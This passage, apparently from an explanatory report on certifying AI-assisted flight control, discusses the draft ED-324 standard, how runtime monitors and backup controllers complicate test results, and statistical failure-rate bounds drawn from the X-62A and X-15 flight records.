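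ED-324 may give Europe and the US a common method, because industry committees from both are writing it together. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as still a draft on 2 October. Regulators would have to decide whether and how to accept the finished version.

### How much a flight record can establish

Like any hardware trial, a flight includes the real actuators, sensors and bending, so the differences Hefron's team saw between flight and simulation are useful even though they caused no accident.

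Most of the failures in NASA's adaptive tests were programmed. The canard multiplier changed the apparent stability of an intact F-15, and the frozen stabilator was a software command. Real damage could also change the aircraft's drag, bend its structure or break a sensor. The tests show how the controllers handled the changes engineers selected, with a conventional system ready to take over.

Protection also makes the results harder to interpret. In the backup example, the monitor trips at 0.81, although the learned controller might have recovered from 0.95. A trip therefore does not put an upper bound on the controller's margin. The absence of trips is more informative, provided the team reports automatic trips as well as pilot interventions.

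The X-62A's 21 flights are also too few to establish a low failure rate. If they had been independent, failure-free trials of one unchanged controller, they would put its failure rate below 13 percent per flight with 95 percent confidence. But the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, so this bound doesn't apply to the final version.

The third X-15 completed 64 flights, all with the adaptive system, and was lost on its 65th. If the flights are treated as independent trials, the first 64 support a loss rate below 4.6 percent per flight, and the loss on the 65th is consistent with that bound.
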